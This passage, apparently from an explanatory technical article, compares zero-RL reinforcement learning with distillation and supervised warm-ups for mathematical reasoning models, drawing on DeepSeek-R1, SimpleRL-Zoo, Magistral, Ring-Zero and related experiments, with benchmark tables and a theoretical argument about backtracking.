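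Even the number of responses is an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a response of 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computation as one of 1,000. The total number of tokens generated and trained on would be a better measure, and processor-hours would show how much computing time a run takes in practice. These three papers state their efficiency claims only in training steps.

The training time that DeepSeek disclosed for R1-Zero comes to about 101,000 processor-hours, which is only a rough guide to the compute used in the 32B runs. DeepSeek's model activates 37 billion parameters per token, so the arithmetic per token is similar, but its responses could be up to 65,536 tokens long, compared with 20,480 in DAPO. Tang and colleagues report the hardware used for Ring-Zero but not the length of the run, so its processor-hours can't be calculated.

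A small number of training responses, together with the short response limit and the small problem set, may explain much of SimpleRL-Zoo-32B's low score. SimpleRL-Zoo's runs on Mistral-Small-24B lasted about 100 rounds of 8,192 responses. If the 32B run was similar, it used about 0.8 million responses, a twelfth of Open-Reasoner-Zero's total.

### The gap to the distilled model

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the only model in the first table trained on worked reasoning examples, and it has the highest score. Its lead of 25.6 points over DeepSeek's zero-RL run is too large to be due to chance. For a developer who wanted a good 32B mathematics model in early 2025 and could use R1's responses, fine-tuning on them was clearly a better choice than zero-RL.

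The distilled model was trained on examples generated by R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters (671 billion) and had already been through two rounds of reinforcement learning. The distilled model benefits from what R1 learned, whereas a zero-RL model has to find its own solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation is a better training method than reinforcement learning.

The training data also differed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a fine-tuning set of 804,745 examples that average 5,355 tokens. About 395,000 are mathematics problems, 211,000 involve code, and most of the rest cover general requests. DAPO trained on 17,000 problems and Open-Reasoner-Zero on 129,000, all supplied with final answers only.

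The fine-tuning set contains 4.3 billion tokens. Five million responses in a reinforcement-learning run would contain as many if they averaged about 850 tokens each, and responses in these runs often grew to several thousand. Training the student therefore probably took much less compute than zero RL, even with a few passes through the examples. This comparison excludes the compute used to train R1 and generate the examples, which a developer without access to a strong teacher would also need.

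The size of the gap also depends on which systems are compared. VAPO closed about half of it without any worked examples. A better teacher widens it again, as the student that Tang and colleagues trained on Ring-Zero's traces reached 78.4. With a less dominant teacher, the gap can disappear. *Magistral* reports that, in a 24B model, reinforcement learning alone did about as well on AIME 2024 as distillation from Magistral Medium.

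### Magistral Medium and R1

Mistral compared Magistral Medium with DeepSeek's published results. Neither Magistral Medium nor R1-Zero had a cold start, while R1 did.

| Benchmark | Magistral Medium | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.6 | 71.0 (later 77.9) | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.8 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 65.9 |

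Magistral Medium trails R1 on all five benchmarks. The gap on each of the two AIME contests is less than two problems, but R1 was probably the stronger model because it leads on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium leads R1-Zero by 2.6 points if one uses DeepSeek's original figure for R1-Zero, and trails it by 4.3 if one uses the revised figure.

These scores can't show how much a cold start contributed to R1's lead, because DeepSeek and Mistral pretrained different models on different data, and Mistral began from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

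Scores also depend on how correct answers are counted. *Magistral* reports that Magistral Medium scores 73.6 on AIME 2024 with single answers and 90.0 with majority voting over 64 samples. That difference is larger than the gap between VAPO and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a majority-vote score from one project isn't comparable to a single-answer score from another.

### Ring-Zero and the leading models of 2026

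By July 2026, the strongest models were solving nearly every AIME problem. Tang and colleagues list eight models from other developers next to Ring-Zero:

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 98.3 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 98.2 | 87.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 97.0 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 96.4 | 92.7 | 86.0 |
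| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 95.7 | 96.7 | 83.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 95.3 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro Max | 94.6 | 95.2 | 89.8 |
| Ring-Zero, best result | 93.2 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 66.3 |
| Ring-Zero, first RL stage only | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |

AIME no longer separates these models well. GPT-5.5 leads Ring-Zero's best result by 5.1 points, or about one and a half problems. On the harder IMOAnswerBench, the two models are 15.9 points apart.

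Tang and colleagues call Ring-Zero's performance comparable to that of frontier models, which is fair for AIME 2026. But on every test in the table, Ring-Zero's best result beats only MiniMax M2.7. It ranks eighth of nine on all of them except the November 2025 HMMT contest, where it ranks seventh of eight because the paper gives no Kimi K2.6 score. This consistency across tests is stronger evidence that Ring-Zero was behind than any single gap in scores.

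The best result was also measured after self-distillation. After the first RL stage, the only part of the pipeline that is strictly zero RL, the model scores below all eight others on every test. The table cannot show how much of that deficit is due to the missing warm-up, because the other models also had different pretraining and reinforcement learning.

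## Experiments that vary only the warm-up

To measure what a warm-up contributes, a team has to train one model with and without it and keep everything else fixed. No published experiment does this perfectly, but several come much closer than comparisons between different companies' models. Their results seem to conflict, since a warm-up lowered the final scores in *SimpleRL-Zoo* but raised most of them at Mistral.

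### Short solutions before reinforcement learning

SimpleRL-Zoo tested whether it still makes sense to fine-tune a model on ordinary worked solutions before reinforcement learning, as was usual before R1. The study fine-tuned the Mistral-Small-24B base model on about 15,000 short solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and saved the model after 100 and 500 steps. It then ran the same reinforcement learning from both checkpoints and the base model.

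The fine-tuned models started well ahead of the base model, but the base model finished with higher accuracy and longer responses. More fine-tuning increased their final shortfall. The 100-step model peaked at lower levels of enumeration, verification and backtracking than the base model. In the 500-step model, enumeration and verification declined late in training. The team shows these results as curves and gives no final scores.

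A second experiment does come with numbers. Here the warm-up used OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction-tuning dataset, with 512 examples per step, so that about 800 steps made one pass through the data. The scores are from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning steps before RL | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
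| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 32.3 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 30.7 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 23.3 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 34.4 |
| 2,000 | 89.8 | 49.0 | 18.1 | 33.5 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 34.0 |

About two-thirds of the drop came within the first 200 steps, a quarter of one pass through the data. Scores fell most on the harder tests. Between the first row and the last, the GSM8K score fell by 4 points, while the OlympiadBench score fell by more than half.

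The small drop after 10 steps may not be real. The average in the first row includes an AIME score of 16.7 from a single run, but the same model averaged 13.1 over 32 runs. The 10-step model's AIME score of 10.4 must be an average over several runs, because no single run on 30 problems can produce it. Replacing 16.7 with 13.1 would lower the first row's average to 49.0, less than a point above the second row's.

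That can't account for the larger losses, but the shared settings may have favoured the base model. Mistral raised the upper clipping limit for its fine-tuned 24B model, whose responses were less varied, while SimpleRL-Zoo kept the usual limit of 1.2. The KL penalty may also have worked against the fine-tuned models. If the reference model was the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, as is usual, the penalty kept them close to the style of the examples they were fine-tuned on.

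The experiment with short solutions has another weakness, because the solutions came from the same two collections as the reinforcement-learning problems. If the team used 512 examples per step there too, 500 steps made about 17 passes through the 15,000 solutions. A model that remembers the solution to a question will often answer it correctly all 8 times, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group are correct. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the losses after general instruction-tuning.

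### Long traces from a stronger model

Mistral trained Mistral Small 3, its 24-billion-parameter model, in three ways: with fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's reasoning traces, with reinforcement learning, and with both. The combination is the released Magistral Small. *Magistral* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | RL only | Fine-tuning, then RL | Gain from the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
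| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 4.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | −0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 9.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 5.0 |

(The last column compares the combination with reinforcement learning alone.)

The warm-up helped on the two AIME contests and on code but made almost no difference on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Neither AIME gain is conclusive by itself, but the average of the two is 7.9 points. If the gap on one contest has a standard error of about 5.5 points, as estimated earlier for Qwen2.5-32B models, the average has a standard error of about 3.9, so the gain is about two standard errors. The code results make it more believable.

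Reinforcement learning alone did about as well overall as fine-tuning alone. Mistral presents this as evidence that small models can also learn to reason by reinforcement learning, contradicting DeepSeek's result with Qwen2.5-32B, where the distilled model was far ahead. But DeepSeek started from a plain base model, while Mistral fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 3 and probably used it for the run with only reinforcement learning too. That checkpoint already scored 32.2 on AIME 2024, so strictly speaking none of Mistral's runs is zero RL.

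When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 65.4% to 70.7%, but accuracy with majority voting over 64 answers fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, majority-vote accuracy stayed at 76.7%. The fall on AIME 2024 is only two problems, so it may be chance. Still, the scores suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made the fine-tuned model give the right answer more often on problems where that was already its most common answer.

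The comparison has other confounds. The fine-tuning data covered a much wider set of prompts than the reinforcement learning data, because Mistral found that variety mattered for a cold start, while a small set of clean, difficult problems was enough for reinforcement learning. Mistral also chose the fine-tuned checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which slightly inflates that score in the table. As with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the fine-tuned model also benefited from its teacher's reinforcement learning.

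Mistral also tried a warm-up on the larger model, Mistral Medium 3, fine-tuning it on about 1.3 million R1-generated responses from two public collections. It then ran reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. Reinforcement learning added more than 12 points on AIME 2025 and about 5 on LiveCodeBench, although GPQA Diamond fell from 72.9 to 71.0. Mistral describes the result as on par with R1 in mathematics and code.

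If that means equal scores, this model beat Magistral Medium, which had no reasoning warm-up, by about 5 points on AIME 2025 and 6 on LiveCodeBench. The two runs also used different problems and training stages, so the warm-up may not account for all of the difference. The experiment does show that a model can still learn a good deal from reinforcement learning after imitating over a million long traces.

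### Distillation in place of reinforcement learning

Tang and colleagues compared zero RL with distillation on the same 104-billion-parameter base model. The distilled version's teacher was the expert from their first stage of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Zero RL | Distilled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 77.2 | 13.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3 | 78.0 | 12.7 |
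| HMMT February 2025 | 55.2 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 54.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 50.3 | 62.6 | 12.3 |

The differences are large and nearly the same on all six contests, so the choice of problems can't explain them. The paper doesn't say outright which expert was the teacher, but it was almost certainly the trillion-parameter model, which scored 89.1 on AIME 2024 after the first stage, 2.9 points above the distilled student. If the teacher had been the 104B model itself, the student would have beaten its teacher by 15 points.

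Distillation brought the student close to a teacher about ten times its size, while reinforcement learning alone had left it far behind. Tang and colleagues conclude that distillation is more sample-efficient but passes on only what the teacher has already learned. The teacher here was itself trained by zero RL.

This experiment doesn't answer the question about a cold start, though, because the team reports no reinforcement learning on the 104B model after distillation. Such training might have pushed the model past its teacher or gained little.

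### A small model with one solution or many

Bansal and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison, using the one-billion-parameter model they pretrained themselves. At each pretraining checkpoint, they compared reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and the two in sequence. They trained every run until it stopped improving, so none was cut off too early, as the 100 steps in the SimpleRL-Zoo experiment may have been.

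On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised single-answer accuracy from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning alone and matched the single-answer accuracy of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning warm-up used one written solution per question.

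The team repeated the comparison using all of the roughly 23 solutions per question in the training data, and this time the warm-up helped. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-answer accuracy, while fine-tuning alone gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because getting so many good solutions from people or a stronger model is expensive. Developers with access to a strong reasoning model may find it more realistic, since they can sample as many traces as they can afford.

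On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Adding more mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining closed the gap between reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuning on one solution per question, perhaps because the text supplied the missing skills earlier.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution or many. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged. A developer who needs a general model would have to offset this loss, for example by mixing other data into the warm-up, as Mistral and DeepSeek both did.

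The team then tried dropping the fixed order. At each step, it averaged one update from the supervised examples with one from reinforcement learning. At every checkpoint, this method had the highest chance of producing at least one correct answer in 32 attempts among the methods that used a single solution per question.

### Why short solutions might hold a model back

These results probably differ because of what the examples contain. A textbook solution goes straight from the question to the answer without any failed attempts, so a model that imitates it learns to commit to one approach. A long trace from a reasoning model includes dead ends, checks and changes of plan, which a model would otherwise have to discover during reinforcement learning.

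The reward can't reinforce a habit that the model hardly ever shows in its sampled responses. Suppose a base model checks its work in 1% of its responses. With 8,192 responses per step, as in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, it produces about 82 examples of checking per step. If fine-tuning on short solutions cuts the rate to 0.01%, it produces less than one per step on average.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves a version of the claim about dead ends for a simple search problem. The model starts at a fork with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds", each a pair of points joined by $L$ parallel paths. The model chooses each move based only on the previous move, which indicates its direction of travel but not the target's location. After pretraining, it picks at random among the available moves, including turning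 back.

The supervised examples are shortest paths to a target. They teach the model always to keep going forward. But they never show a walker coming back from a dead end, so the choices the model makes while retreating stay random. At the near end of each diamond, one path leads on towards the fork and $L$ lead back into the diamond. If the model takes one of these, its training carries it all the way to the dead end again. The chance of retreating along a whole branch without turning round is

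$$\left(\frac{L}{L+1}\cdot\frac{1}{L+1}\right)^{K}$$

The first factor is the chance of crossing a diamond backwards, and the second is the chance of leaving it in the right direction. With $L = 5$, a retreat succeeds about once in 373 attempts when $K = 3$ and about once in 7 trillion when $K = 15$.

Reinforcement learning behaves differently because the model trains on its own walks, which include wrong branches. Write $\Theta_{s,a}$ for the parameter that controls move $a$ from state $s$. Its gradient is

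$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{s,a}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d_x(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(\bar h_x(s) - h_x(a)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the target, $d_x(s)$ is how often the walker visits the state, $h_x(a)$ is the expected number of steps still to go after the move, and $\bar h_x(s)$ is the average of that number over all moves. The model learns something about every state it visits, including those on the way back. At first, a retreating walker in the middle of a branch may learn the wrong lesson, since it could have turned round by accident on the correct branch. Once the model reliably walks forward, such accidents stop, and the model learns to keep retreating as well.

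After this training, the model goes to the end of a wrong branch and straight back, and needs about $4WK$ steps to find the target. In Wei and Kim's simulation of 15 branches of 15 diamonds with $L = 5$, the search time fell to 900 steps. They state that the search time after supervised training is proportional to $WL^K$, but their recurrence multiplies it by $(L+1)^2/L$ for each diamond, which is more than $L$, so the gap is even wider for a fixed $L$. An outside program that stops the model from repeating moves reduces the gap to a factor of $L$.

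The last theorem, the most relevant to the warm-up, shows that supervised training on walks from the model trained by reinforcement learning, including its wrong turns, produces a model that searches just as efficiently. Supervised training on shortest paths therefore fails in this problem only because those paths contain no backtracking.

The assumptions limit how far this result applies to language models. Each state in the theorem has its own parameters, so learning to walk forward can't affect how the model retreats. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, and in *SimpleRL-Zoo* the short solutions did seem to affect later checking. The proof also uses exact gradients, without sampling noise. A walk ends only when it reaches the target, so every walk counts as correct, and rewards differ only because of a penalty for length. R1-Zero had a limit on response length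 but no length penalty. Wei and Kim expect such a limit to work equally well but don't prove it.

They also compare supervised training with reinforcement learning, but don't analyse one followed by the other. In their model, a warm-up on shortest paths leaves the retreating moves unchanged, so later reinforcement learning could probably still improve them. The theorem explains why short solutions don't teach backtracking, but not why they would lower the best performance a later run can reach. The sampling argument is a better candidate for explaining that.

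### Cases that don't fit

The distinction between short solutions and long traces explains most of the results, but not all of them:

| Starting model | Warm-up examples | Result compared with RL alone | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B base | Short mathematics solutions | Worse | Yes |
| Mistral-Small-24B base | General instruction data | Worse | Yes, if most answers were short |
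| Mistral Small 3 | Long traces from Magistral Medium | Better on AIME and code, about equal on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond | Mostly |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Long traces from R1 | Probably better | Yes |
| 104B Ling base | Traces from a stronger model, no RL afterwards | Better | Yes |
| 1B base, GSM8K | One solution per question | About equal | No |
| 1B base, GSM8K | About 23 solutions per question | Better | No |
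| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of long examples | Apparently worse on AIME at first | No |

The results on the 1B model suggest that the effect of a warm-up depends on the difficulty of the problems. Grade-school problems need few changes of plan, so a model loses little by committing to one approach. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, too, GSM8K scores barely fell after a long warm-up, while scores on olympiad problems fell sharply. The effect also depends on the strength of the base model. On MATH, the 1B model had few correct answers of its own to reinforce, so training on written solutions gave it skills it lacked. Mistral-Small-24B already solved 44% of MATH-500 and had less to gain from them.

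The benefit of 23 solutions per question suggests that variety can partly replace length. A model trained on many ways to reach the same answer doesn't learn to prefer a single one, so reinforcement learning has more approaches to select from.

DeepSeek's scores for R1's intermediate checkpoints are harder to explain. The cold start appears to have lowered the AIME score below R1-Zero's, and later stages restored it. The cold-start examples were long, and many were based on R1-Zero's own outputs, so they should have preserved its way of reasoning. Perhaps a few thousand examples were too few to pass on what R1-Zero had learned over 10,400 steps. The later stages also added new data, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

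Length can't be the whole explanation, since Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment with Llama showed that the reasoning habits in an example matter more than its length or correctness. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning on the form of a response was enough to prepare the OLMo-2-1B base model for reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning itself. The paper suggests that larger models may need even less preparation, but doesn't test this. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also supports keeping fine-tuning brief, since 10 steps of general fine-tuning did little harm and 200 did a lot.

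The strength of the teachers could also explain the successes. Magistral Medium, R1 and the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model had all been trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems, and their traces contained better mathematics as well as more checking. None of these experiments compares short and long solutions from the same teacher.

The self-distillation stage of the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run, in which the model was its own teacher, comes closest to such a test. The base model fine-tuned on the teacher's shortened responses scored 3.2 points higher than the teacher on AIME 2024, and more reinforcement learning added another 1.2. So a warm-up can help without a stronger teacher, and shortened traces can be good preparation if they keep the useful reasoning. But Tang and colleagues report no run that instead continued the first stage with the same amount of computation,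 so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.
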